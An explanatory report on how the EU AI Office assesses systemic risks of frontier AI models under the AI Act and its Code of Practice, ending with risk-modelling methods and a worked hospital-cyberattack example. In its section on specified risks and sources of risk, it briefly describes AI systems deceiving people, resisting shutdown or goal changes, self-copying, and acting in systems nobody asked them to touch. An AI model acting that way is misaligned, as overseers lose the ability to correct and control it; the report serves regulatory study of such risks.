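# How regulators can assess the systemic risks of frontier AI models

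## The AI Office, its powers and the assessment it supervises

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of it concerns AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications, but one chapter covers the models on which those products are built. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the providers of these models, meaning the companies that develop them and place them on the EU market. The Commission alone has authority over these models, while national authorities enforce much of the rest of the Act.

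Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce the risks their models pose to the EU as a whole. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to compel these providers to show how they did so.

### Which models the rules cover

A general-purpose AI model can do many different things, and other companies can build it into many different products. The legal definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, requires "significant generality" and excludes models still in research and not yet on the market. Because generality is hard to measure, the Commission's guidelines use a rough indicator. According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, the AI Office looks for more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) in training, together with an ability to generate language, or images or video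 from text. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* says every provider of such a model must have technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content.

A much smaller group of models, those "with systemic risk", carries extra duties. Systemic risk is roughly a risk that comes with the most advanced capabilities and can spread widely through the EU market. A model is in this group if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the current text of the law presumes this once training has taken more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the figure for general-purpose models. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of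 independent experts who advise the AI Office. The criteria for designation include test results, the number of users, scalability and access to tools, according to a European Commission question-and-answer document.

The threshold is therefore a presumption and can be wrong in either direction. A model trained with less computing power may be as capable as one above the threshold, and designation exists partly for that case. A provider above the threshold can argue that its model poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics, as Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* describes, but it must still give notice first. Hannes Snellman's *Recital 112* gives the deadline as two weeks after the model meets the threshold or after the provider learns that it will. The provider usually learns this before the model meets the threshold, because training runs that large are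 planned in advance.

So far the main complaint about the threshold is that it will catch too many models. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial online edition of the code discussed below, carries a statement by the experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter. They had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would come under the systemic-risk rules, and they warned of estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 operations within a few years. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The threshold was still 10^25 in the text as consolidated on 27 July 2026.

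### Who does the assessing

Article 55 sets out the extra duties. According to the text in RGPD's *Article 55*, the provider must evaluate its model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, which includes deliberately attacking the model to find its weaknesses and documenting the results. It must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level and their sources, whether these arise from developing, selling or using the model. It must also track and report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and tampering.

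The provider is responsible for all of this work. The AI Office checks the provider's assessment and can run its own tests if it has reason to. One argument for this arrangement is that the provider has the model, the training records and the engineers, and can begin testing months before anyone outside sees the model. The drawback is that the company that profits from a release also writes the argument that the release is safe. The Act also does not require providers to wait for the Office's approval before launch, so a weak assessment can reach the Office at about the same time as the model reaches the public. Effective supervision therefore depends heavily on how well outsiders can check the provider's assessment.

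### The powers, in order of severity

The Office begins with conversation. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls "technical compliance dialogues" with providers a first tool of choice, and says that these will continue and perhaps intensify now that the Office has formal powers. If dialogue is not enough, the Office can do the following, with the mildest power first:

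1. Demand documents and information (Article 91), such as technical documentation and reports on the model.
2. Evaluate the model itself (Article 92), if the information is insufficient or the scientific panel has raised an alert about systemic risk. The Office can appoint independent experts for this and require access to the model, including its source code.
3. Require the provider to put something right (Article 93), either by meeting a duty it has neglected or by adding safeguards.
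4. Require the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it (also Article 93).

Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes how the Office can settle a matter before it demands access or measures. It may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and if the provider offers commitments that address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. EU competition law has a similar procedure, which lets a company change its conduct without a formal finding that it broke the law. Christoph thinks this could become a powerful tool if the early commitments have substance. If they are vague, he expects providers to doubt the Office's willingness to confront them.

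Fines enforce each of these steps. The maximum is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the fixed sum matters only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* sets the same 3% maximum for withholding information or refusing access as for breaching the Act itself. Christoph gives a 1% ceiling for those two offences, which appears to be a mistake. Under that lower ceiling, a provider would have faced a smaller maximum fine for hiding a bad assessment than for submitting one.

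The procedure for using these powers came later, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August 2026. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written answer. It has five years from the conduct in question to impose the fine. Each investigative step restarts this period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time spent in court. Where there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the Commission makes an initial finding that a provider has broken the rules, it can keep a model off the market even before opening proceedings.

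### Dates, and what the Digital Omnibus changed

Providers of models placed on the market from 2 August 2025 onwards have had to comply since that date, but the Commission's enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the law firm WSGR advises providers to document which deadline applies to each model. The later deadline probably matters less than it seems, since companies tend to replace their leading models well within two years.

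The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and in force since 27 July 2026, postponed a large part of the AI Act. It moved the main duties for "high-risk" AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. High-risk is a separate category, for products used in sensitive fields such as employment or education. The Omnibus did not change the classification of models with systemic risk, the duties of their providers, the powers listed above, or the dates for any of these.

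The Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office sole authority over most AI systems that a company builds on its own model, so a single supervisor now oversees both a chatbot and the model inside it. For those systems, the Office can also inspect business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and impose daily penalty payments, which it cannot do for models as such. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) describes the arrangement as a detailed regime in its own right. The new articles let the Office use what it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act. On its face, that would let the Office use papers found while inspecting a chatbot when judging the risk assessment of the underlying model, though nobody has yet tested this in court.

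The other change concerns codes of practice, and it bears directly on how much a provider's signature is worth.

### The Code of Practice and its signatories

Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks but gives little detail on how. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, provides that detail. Independent experts drafted it with comments from companies, civil society and academics. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers of general-purpose models, while the third, on safety and security, applies only to the few whose models carry systemic risk. Below, "the Code" refers mainly to this third chapter.

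The Code is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that it is an adequate way for providers to demonstrate compliance with the Act, but the Code's own text, as Zacherl reproduces it, says that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". The preamble to the Omnibus likewise says that such codes have limited legal effect and give no "presumption of conformity". That presumption is reserved for official European standards. A company that follows such a standard counts as compliant on the matters the standard covers, until someone shows otherwise. Because a code does not confer this presumption, the Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve one by a formal legal act. The Commission now publishes an assessment of whether a code is adequate.

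A signatory can thus follow the Code in good faith and still breach the Act. Departing from the Code would be evidence against a provider, but it does not seem to be an offence in itself, because Article 101 allows fines only for breaches of the Act and refusals to cooperate.

Signing the Code does change the scrutiny a company can expect. The European Commission (2025) has said that enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they adhere to the Code. A provider that does not sign must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", in the Act's wording as quoted in *Article 55*, and the Commission judges whether they are adequate. In practice, the company has to design and defend its own assessment method. Christoph adds that, under the Commission's guidelines, non-signatories can expect more requests for information and will have to answer them in more detail.

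About 26 companies were among the first to sign, Kroet (2025) reported on the day the Commission published their names. By September 2026, the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI has signed only the safety chapter and must show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta is the most prominent company not to have signed. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the leading Chinese developers, are not on the list either, though whether a given model of theirs carries systemic risk is a separate question. The number of signatories is a poor measure of the Code's reach, because many are small firms to which the safety chapter may never apply. A better indication is that, according to the Commission, most of the relevant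 providers of the most advanced models have signed.

The signatories have also set up a Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, to help them apply the Code coherently.

### One model through the assessment cycle

A provider that follows the Code first adopts a Framework, a standing document describing how it assesses and manages systemic risk across all its models. It then takes each model through a four-step cycle, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) sets out measure by measure. To see how the steps connect, suppose that a company has trained a model called Heron with 4 × 10^25 operations, has notified the Commission and wants to launch in the spring.

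The company first identifies the risks by drawing up a list from the Code's catalogue, what it knows about Heron and incidents with earlier models. One risk on the list is that Heron might enable people with little training to break into hospital networks. The company turns this into a risk scenario in which an extortion gang gets access to Heron through a stolen account, uses the model to find a flaw in a hospital's remote login software, and locks the patient records until the hospital pays.

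Next the company analyses that risk. It gathers evidence that doesn't depend on Heron, such as how these gangs operate today and how well hospitals defend themselves. It also uses model evaluations, in which testers have Heron attack a simulated hospital network. Heron gets in on 6 of 40 attempts, or 15%. The company then models the steps that lead from a stolen account to a closed ward, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.

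The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable. The Framework defines risk tiers in advance, and in this example a model enters the upper tier when it succeeds in at least 20% of such attempts. Heron's result is between 10% and 20%. But the Code requires a safety margin, because testers may have missed some of what a model can do, and this company has set its margin so that any result above 10% counts as upper tier. Heron does not yet have the safeguards required for that tier, so the company must delay the launch until it does.

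The fourth step is to mitigate and reassess. The company trains Heron to refuse such requests and sets up monitoring to catch accounts that look like attackers. Before launch, the Code requires it to repeat the cycle from the beginning with these safeguards in place. On the second pass, the team notices that customers who buy access through a reseller bypass the monitoring. It closes that gap, repeats the cycle and finds the remaining risk acceptable. The company then documents all this in a Model Report for the AI Office and puts Heron on the market.

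The company chose almost every number in this example, including the 20%, the 10% and the 40 attempts, and it also chose to simulate a hospital rather than a power station. The Code requires the company to justify such choices but mostly leaves the company to make them. When the AI Office checks an assessment, much of its work will be asking whether these choices were reasonable and whether another provider with a similar model chose differently.

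After launch, the company keeps monitoring how people use Heron and runs lighter tests at points fixed in its Framework, such as after a set period or a certain amount of further training. It must repeat the full cycle if the reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold, or if the way people use the model changes substantially. Suppose that eight months later the company lets Heron work unattended for days at a time, with its own command line. The company has to start again from the first step, because the 15% figure came from a model that stopped after an hour.

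## What makes a risk systemic

The company behind Heron put hospital break-ins on its list of risks. It could have listed hundreds of others, such as biased hiring advice or wrong train times, but the AI Act requires it to assess only systemic risks. Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must meet three conditions. It must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning from the model into the products that other companies build on it, and on to their users.

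Lawyers disagree about how to interpret much of this. In the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026), the commentary's editor said that many of the most consequential provisions "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation". Karathanasis points out in *Fitting "Systemic Risks" into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP* that "high-impact" and "significant impact" are also easy to confuse, although the first describes where a risk comes from and the second describes how far its effects go.

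### Testing the three conditions

Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the threshold rises whenever someone releases a better model. It is harder to say when a risk is *specific* to such capabilities, and *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) distinguishes three readings. The strictest requires the whole category of risk to be new with the most advanced models, which would exclude almost every risk, since older models already give some help with cyberattacks and disinformation. The loosest would include nearly every risk, because it requires only that the risk come from something the most advanced models do, such as writing text, even if weaker models do it too. The third is an increase test, which requires the probability and severity of harm,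 taken together, to be significantly higher with the most advanced models than with weaker ones.

Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open definition, but they conclude that the increase test is current law. The test fits the Act's general definition of risk, which combines probability and severity. It also fits the Act's preamble, which describes systemic risks as growing with capability and reach, according to the European Commission's *Recital 110* page.

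The test compares Heron, which broke into the simulated hospital on 6 of 40 attempts, with a weaker model under the same conditions. If the weaker model never gets in, the risk is plausibly specific to Heron's level of capability. If it gets in 5 times, the difference is a single attempt, and the company can argue that the risk isn't systemic, even though either model could close a ward. Hacker and colleagues accept that, under current law, a risk doesn't count as systemic if it is about as high with weaker models, however high it is in absolute terms.

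The assessment therefore depends heavily on which weaker model the company picks for comparison, and neither the Act nor the Code specifies one. A company that compares each model with its own previous release could find every increase in risk too small to be significant, even if the risk doubles over two years. Guidance could prevent this fairly easily by fixing the comparison, for instance to models of a stated age or to what people can do without any model.

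Hacker and colleagues argue that the market condition covers more than commercial harm, even though the Act rests on the EU's power to harmonise its internal market. The definition treats harm to fundamental rights as one way of affecting the market, so on their reading a provider cannot ignore harm to human dignity or democratic debate just because it barely affects trade. They add that discrimination also has economic costs, since biased hiring tools put people in the wrong jobs and biased credit scoring cuts groups off from capital. An assessor can test this condition by estimating how many people and businesses in the EU the model reaches and how bad the foreseeable harm would be. The condition probably excludes little, since most harms large enough to worry a regulator also cost somebody a lot of money.

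The value-chain condition is easiest to apply to flaws that products inherit. If a widely used language model is biased, the bias can turn up in hiring, lending and content moderation at once. The condition is harder to apply to a terrorist who needs only one chatbot and one laboratory. In that case, the dangerous capability spreads through every product with access to the model, but the harm happens in one place. The Act's wording seems to allow for this, because it can be read as requiring that the *risk* be able to spread, whereas the Code, in the text that Zacherl reproduces, requires that the *impact* be able to spread.

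The Code also lists six features that help show a risk is systemic, though none is essential. The risk may grow with the model's capabilities, grow with its reach, materialise quickly, set off other risks, be hard to reverse, or involve a few people doing disproportionate harm. The terrorist example fits the last feature well.

### Classifying the model and classifying the risk

The Act uses the phrase "systemic risk" for two separate decisions. Article 51 determines whether a model belongs in the regulated group, mostly through the computing threshold. Article 3(65) determines which of that model's risks the provider must assess. For the first decision, the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, has proposed a framework that adds safety benchmarks to capability triggers.

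According to *Recital 111* in the preamble, systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities, so a model with such capabilities should count as presenting systemic risk. Hacker and colleagues object that a highly capable model with near-perfect guardrails might pose no systemic risk, and they argue that classification should require both high capabilities and systemic risk. But under the Commission's guidelines, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a provider has to rebut the presumption that its model has high-impact capabilities, and guardrails don't reduce a model's underlying capabilities. The guidelines seem right on this point, because the assessment is partly meant to find out whether the guardrails work.

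So many of a classified model's risks aren't systemic, and providers of models outside the group have no duties under Article 55, even if those models do widespread harm. Hacker and colleagues give the example of image models, well behind the frontier, that people use to make fake nude pictures of real women and children. The EU has since addressed that problem separately, with a direct ban on non-consensual intimate AI-generated content that DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* lists among the 2026 amendments.

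Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, criticises this arrangement because classification is all or nothing, whereas the rest of the Act scales its duties to the danger, and because the law leaves companies to decide what systemic risk consists of. The Code partly addresses the second criticism.

### The Code's two routes

A signatory to the Code has to identify risks in two ways. The first is an open search for risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The signatory must draw on the Code's examples, which include major accidents, public mental health, discrimination, privacy, the environment, economic security and concentration of power. It compiles a list of candidate risks, considers the nature and sources of each, and decides which are systemic.

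When compiling the list, a signatory must take into account incidents and near misses, what it knows about similar models, and anything relevant that the AI Office or the scientific panel has told it or published. The last requirement is useful to a regulator because the Office can make signatories consider a new risk by publishing a note on it, without waiting for a revision of the Code.

The other route is a fixed list of four "specified systemic risks", which every signatory must assess:

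- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk.** The model enables attacks or accidents, for example by making such weapons significantly easier to develop, obtain or use.
- **Loss of control.** People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model. This could come about because its goals differ from what people intended, because it deceives them, or because it copies or improves itself.
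- **Cyber offence.** The model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example by finding software flaws and writing the code to exploit them.
- **Harmful manipulation.** The model enables someone to distort beliefs or behaviour strategically, targeting large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions.

A signatory can't argue at the outset that these four risks don't meet the conditions of Article 3(65). *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) calls the list a mandatory floor. But when the provider analyses the risks, it still has to estimate how much the model increases three of the four, because the Code describes them partly in terms of what a model makes "significantly" easier or worse.

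The open search for other risks is much weaker in practice because the provider decides which ones qualify. Hacker and colleagues doubt that discrimination or environmental damage will get serious attention through this search, and say the focus is clearly on the four listed risks.

### Capabilities, propensities and affordances

The Code sorts the sources of risk under three headings. *Capabilities* are what a model can do, such as finding software flaws, planning over long periods or recognising that it is being tested. *Propensities* are what it tends to do, such as inventing facts, discriminating or resisting changes to its goals. *Affordances* are what its setting allows it to do, and include its tools, its computing power and how closely people supervise it. The Code groups affordances with other outside factors, such as the number of users and how easily someone could remove the guardrails.

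Heron's skill at finding a flaw in the hospital's login software is a capability. Any tendency Heron has to carry on into systems that nobody asked it to touch is a propensity. The command line and the days of unsupervised work that the company later gave it are affordances. An assessor who tests one of these learns little about the others, and affordances can change overnight without further training. The provider also can't see some affordances. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that a model provider can't fully anticipate the risks that arise only after another company builds the model into an agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision.

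The Code counts propensities and affordances as sources of systemic risk, but Article 3(65) of the Act requires the risk to be specific to capabilities. A tendency to invent facts, for example, is not an advanced capability and may well shrink as models improve.

### Finance, platforms and California

The phrase "systemic risk" comes from finance, where its meaning differs from that in the AI Act. Hacker and colleagues quote one of the most cited financial definitions, the risk of "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts". In the bank runs of the 1930s, local failures set off others, so people who study financial risk look at the links between institutions. The assessment under the AI Act instead starts from one product and its capabilities. Carey adds that financial systemic risk arises inside the financial system, while much of the risk from AI comes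 from how models interact with society.

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, places systemic-risk duties only on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It lists systemic risks instead of defining the term. The list covers illegal content, fundamental rights, elections, public security, and other areas including public health, gender-based violence and the protection of minors. The DSA sets no market condition and does not require a platform to be technically advanced. It addresses harm that spreads among users, rather than harm that passes from a model into products, as the AI Act does.

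The AI Act and the DSA both apply when a platform builds an AI model into its service. Under the AI Act's preamble, the platform's DSA assessment is then presumed to cover its AI Act duties too, unless significant risks emerge that the DSA doesn't cover. Hacker and colleagues think this can work only if the platform assesses the model and the platform together, since a recommendation system can spread a model's mistake to millions of people.

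California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, a model evading its developer's or user's control, or a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight. The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and it places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

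These numbers make the Californian definition easier to apply, but the definition leaves out several kinds of harm. It probably wouldn't cover the gang that uses Heron to lock a hospital's records, because people are directing the attack. The Code covers that case under cyber offence. The Californian definition also doesn't cover mass manipulation as such, or harm that builds up over thousands of small incidents.

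The Californian law is stricter on one point. It disregards information that people can already find elsewhere in substantially similar form, but only if the other source isn't a foundation model, meaning a large model trained on broad data for many uses. A developer therefore can't excuse the information its new model gives out by pointing to an older chatbot that gives out the same, though it could try that argument under the EU's increase test.

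### Three hard cases

ESM3, a biology model from the company EvolutionaryScale, helps researchers design new proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that the EU should regulate ESM3 as a model with systemic risk, and conclude that it does not currently do so. They divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including design and weaponisation. These are their own qualitative judgements, which they did not test by experiment, and they cite other researchers who doubt that such tools add much real-world danger.

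The Act's definition of systemic risk covers only general-purpose models, which excludes ESM3, though the Act leaves some room for argument. Under its preamble, a model counts as general if it has at least a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and was trained on a large amount of data. The smallest ESM3 has 1.4 billion parameters. The criteria for designating a model as a systemic risk also mention biological sequences. But the Commission's guidelines use the ability to generate language as a test of generality, and they list models of "physical systems" as an example of what is excluded. Qureshi and colleagues suggest four remedies. The Commission could designate ESM3 by reading "generality" broadly, or revise its guidelines, which aren't binding. Legislators could amend the Act so that models needn't be general-purpose to be designated, or they could use other laws,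 such as export controls and biosecurity rules.

Dropping the language requirement might not be enough to cover the smallest version, which worries them most and which anyone can download. They give its training compute as 1.07 × 10^24 operations, on 771 billion tokens (units of data), but that figure appears to belong to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, the smallest version would need only about 6.5 × 10^21 operations, some fifteen times below the guidelines' criterion of 10^23 for a general-purpose model. That counts in favour of biosecurity rules written for biological tools, although Qureshi and colleagues note that those initiatives are at an early stage.

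Weaker models also show bias, and the evidence on whether larger models show more of it is mixed. Hacker and colleagues cite research in which larger models show less explicit bias after suitable training, and other work in which implicit bias grows with size. They conclude that large-scale discrimination counts as systemic, partly because people use the most advanced models more widely and trust them more. The argument from wide use is a little hasty, because the definition already covers reach under market impact, and a cheap older model can have more users than the most advanced one. The studies of implicit bias support the conclusion better, if their findings hold for current models.

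Invented facts, or "hallucinations", are even harder to classify as systemic, because their rates tend to fall as models improve. One comparison that Hacker and colleagues cite found rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4, both now several generations old. They see only a "narrow road" to classifying hallucinations as systemic, based on the argument that better models state their errors more convincingly.

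Mental-health harm raises the same problem. Suppose a chatbot deepens some users' delusions or dependence. The Code names public mental health among its examples, so a signatory has to consider this harm. But the increase test also requires evidence that more capable models make the harm more likely or worse, perhaps because they sustain longer and more persuasive conversations. The harm doesn't fit easily under the specified risk of manipulation, which concerns strategic influence over large populations or powerful people. The DSA covers serious harm to mental health, but only on very large platforms and search engines.

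A systemic risk can arise from many models interacting. Suppose banks use trading agents built on three providers' models, all trained on similar data, and the agents all sell in response to the same news. Each provider tests its own model, finds nothing wrong and reports an acceptable risk. In finance, this would be a textbook systemic risk. The Code lists collusion and conflict with other AI systems among its sources of risk, so a provider should at least consider them, but it can't run its competitors' unreleased models. Because the AI Office receives reports from all the signatories, it may be the only body able to notice that several models fail in the same way.

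### Narrow list or broad list

During the drafting of the Code, people disagreed about whether to concentrate on extreme dangers or to give fundamental rights and social harms equal weight. The compromise included both in the open search but put only four risks on the fixed list. In a statement that Zacherl reproduces, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter ask the Commission to confirm the narrow approach by saying in its enforcement priorities that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities.

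The best argument for defining systemic risk narrowly is that companies and regulators have limited attention. A company that must examine thirty risks equally will probably examine most of them badly, and a small regulator will probably have the same problem when it reviews the results. Other laws and authorities also deal with discrimination and unlawful content, but hardly anyone else has the job of checking, before release, whether a new model could help someone make a pathogen.

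One argument for equal treatment is the Act's text. Article 3(65) lists fundamental rights alongside public health and security, and the preamble passage that mentions weapons and cyberattacks also mentions "harmful bias and discrimination". Another argument is that the other laws have gaps. Hacker and colleagues point out that many ordinary chatbots fall outside the high-risk category, and the Omnibus has postponed that category's duties. A company that builds on someone else's model also has limited means of removing its biases.

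The current text requires a systemic risk to be specific to advanced capabilities, as the narrow side argues. But the increase test applies to any subject, so a risk to fundamental rights that grows sharply with capability qualifies even if it isn't one of the four listed risks. The law therefore doesn't support giving every social harm the same scrutiny as those four, or dismissing one because it seems to belong to another regulator. The AI Office could ask providers to record, for each serious candidate risk they drop from the open search, which condition it failed and which weaker model they used for the comparison. This would take perhaps a page per risk and would let the Office see whether two providers had dropped the same risk for incompatible reasons.

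## From a risk to a pathway of harm

After a provider identifies cyber offence as a risk, it still has to work out who might attack whom and what would have to go wrong for the attack to cause harm. Measure 2.2 of the Code therefore requires risk scenarios for every systemic risk the provider identifies. A risk scenario describes one way the risk could lead to harm, such as an extortion gang using Heron to lock a hospital's patient records. The Code requires an "appropriate" number of scenarios at an appropriate level of detail, and the provider decides what counts as appropriate.

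A risk model breaks a scenario into the steps that lead from the AI model to the harm. The gang has to get access to Heron, find a way into the hospital's network, spread through it, disable the backups and do enough damage that the hospital stops treating patients. Measure 3.3 requires signatories to model each systemic risk with "at least state-of-the-art" methods and to build on their scenarios. It doesn't require numbers. Even the later estimate of probability and severity can be a word such as "moderate", according to the text that Zacherl reproduces.

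### Why a test score is not yet a risk

Heron broke into the simulated hospital on 15% of its attempts. That figure alone doesn't show how much danger real hospitals are in. Gangs may already get in that often without Heron, or most attacks may fail later because hospitals keep backups offline. To start assessing the risk, regulators can match the score to a step in an attack, here finding a way into the network, and compare it with how often attackers manage that step today.

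The choice of which step to test can matter more than the score. If attackers already succeed at a step 90% of the time, a model that raises this to 99% makes the whole attack only a tenth more likely to succeed. If they succeed at another step 5% of the time, a model that raises this to 20% makes the attack four times as likely to succeed. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) gives this as a main reason for building risk models, since they show which step is the bottleneck and so which capability most needs testing.

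People often skip this work and present scores as risk. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) turns benchmark results into letter grades for the Code's specified risks, and gives Anthropic a B+ for systemic risk overall and Mistral an F+. One of the underlying tests rates replies to requests for hacking help, from an outright refusal to a complete answer with working code. These grades are useful for comparing how models respond, but a regulator can't tell from a B+ whether to expect two more hospital closures a year or two hundred.

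Some of the steps involve factors that no test of the model covers, such as how well hospitals look after their backups. For these steps, Measure 3.1 requires the provider to gather information that doesn't depend on the model. The Code's suggested sources include incident databases, studies of rival models, forecasts, expert panels, and interviews with people a model might affect.

The scenario also determines how rigorous the testing must be, because the Code requires testers to match the skill of the scenario's attackers when they try to bring out what the model can do. A provider that describes only amateurs can therefore justify a much weaker test than one that describes an experienced gang.

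### Techniques from other safety fields

Engineers in nuclear power and aviation have drawn pathways of this kind for decades, and most methods for AI borrow from them.

An *event tree* starts from one triggering event and follows what could happen next. Suppose a gang steals an account with access to Heron. The provider's monitoring either catches the gang or doesn't, the hospital either notices the intrusion or doesn't, and the backups either work or fail. The analyst calculates the frequency of each possible ending from the frequency of the first event and the chance of each branch.

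A *fault tree* works backwards. The analyst starts from the ending, a closed ward, and asks what must have happened to cause it. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and an OR gate joins causes when any one of them is enough. If a gang has two independent ways into a network and each works 10% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. The tree takes the probabilities of the basic causes as inputs and gives the probability of the ending and the combinations of causes that are enough to produce it.

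*Bow-tie diagrams* join the two. The feared event, say an intruder in control of the hospital's network, goes in the middle, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. The analyst then draws each safeguard as a barrier across the lines it blocks. The diagram usually has no numbers, but it fits on one page and makes it easy to spot a path with no barrier, or a single barrier on which every path depends.

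All these diagrams need numbers to produce an estimate, and new technologies may have no records to supply them. *Structured expert elicitation* instead collects experts' judgements through a set procedure. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses the IDEA protocol, in which experts receive a precise question and whatever evidence exists. Each expert answers alone, the group discusses the answers, and each expert then answers again. Every answer includes a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a level of confidence that the true value lies between the lowest and the highest. The organisers combine the final answers into a range for one number.

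*Bayesian networks* account for how steps influence each other. Suppose half of all gangs are skilled and succeed 80% of the time at both getting in and spreading, while the other half succeed 20% of the time at both. Each step succeeds 50% of the time on average, so multiplying the two gives 25%. The true chance of both succeeding is 34%, because the gangs that get in are mostly the skilled ones. In a Bayesian network, the analyst draws which factors depend on which and gives probabilities for each dependence. The analyst can then calculate the probability of the ending and update it when a new test result comes in. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) favours Bayesian methods because an assessor can begin with expert opinion and revise it as evidence arrives.

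Analysts usually finish with a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer runs the calculation thousands of times, each time drawing every input at random from its range, and the result is a spread of possible harms.

Dividing a pathway into small steps makes each step easier to estimate and to match with a test. But Murray and colleagues warn that an analyst who specifies every step will leave out some routes that real attackers would find, and that experts estimating different steps may picture different attacks. Murray and colleagues stop dividing once an expert can sensibly estimate each step.

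### A worked example

All the figures here are invented. Suppose gangs make 400 serious attempts on EU hospitals each year, 2% succeed, and each success costs €5 million. That makes 8 successes and €40 million of harm a year. The 2% comes from multiplying four steps, where each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded:

| Step | Without Heron | With Heron | Basis for the figure with Heron |
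|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a way in | 20% | 35% | Test on a simulated network, plus expert judgement |
| Spreading through the network | 50% | 50% | Assumed unchanged |
| Disabling the backups | 40% | 40% | Assumed unchanged |
| Stopping the hospital's work | 50% | 50% | Assumed unchanged |
| **Whole attack** | **2%** | **3.5%** | |

Heron scored 15% in the test, where it worked alone against a simulation. The 35% is an estimate for a gang that combines Heron with its own skills against real defences. Deriving that estimate from the test score takes judgement, and this company's experts think the true value could be anywhere from 25% to 60%. The success rate of the whole attack would then be between 2.5% and 6%.

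Heron might also tempt more gangs to try, so the second input to consider is the number of attempts.

| Case | Attempts a year | Success rate | Total harm | Harm added by Heron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without Heron | 400 | 2% | €40 million | – |
| More attacks succeed | 400 | 3.5% | €70 million | €30 million |
| Attempts rise as well | 600 | 3.5% | €105 million | €65 million |
| Same, low success rate | 600 | 2.5% | €75 million | €35 million |
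| Same, high success rate | 600 | 6% | €180 million | €140 million |

Because the calculation multiplies its inputs, a 10% increase in any input raises total harm by 10%. The input that matters most is therefore the one with the widest range relative to its size. Varying the success rate moves the added harm from €35 million to €140 million. If attempts could plausibly range from 400 to 800, with a 3.5% success rate, the added harm would run from €30 million to €100 million. If the cost per success could range from €4 million to €7 million, with 600 attempts, it would run from €52 million to €91 million.

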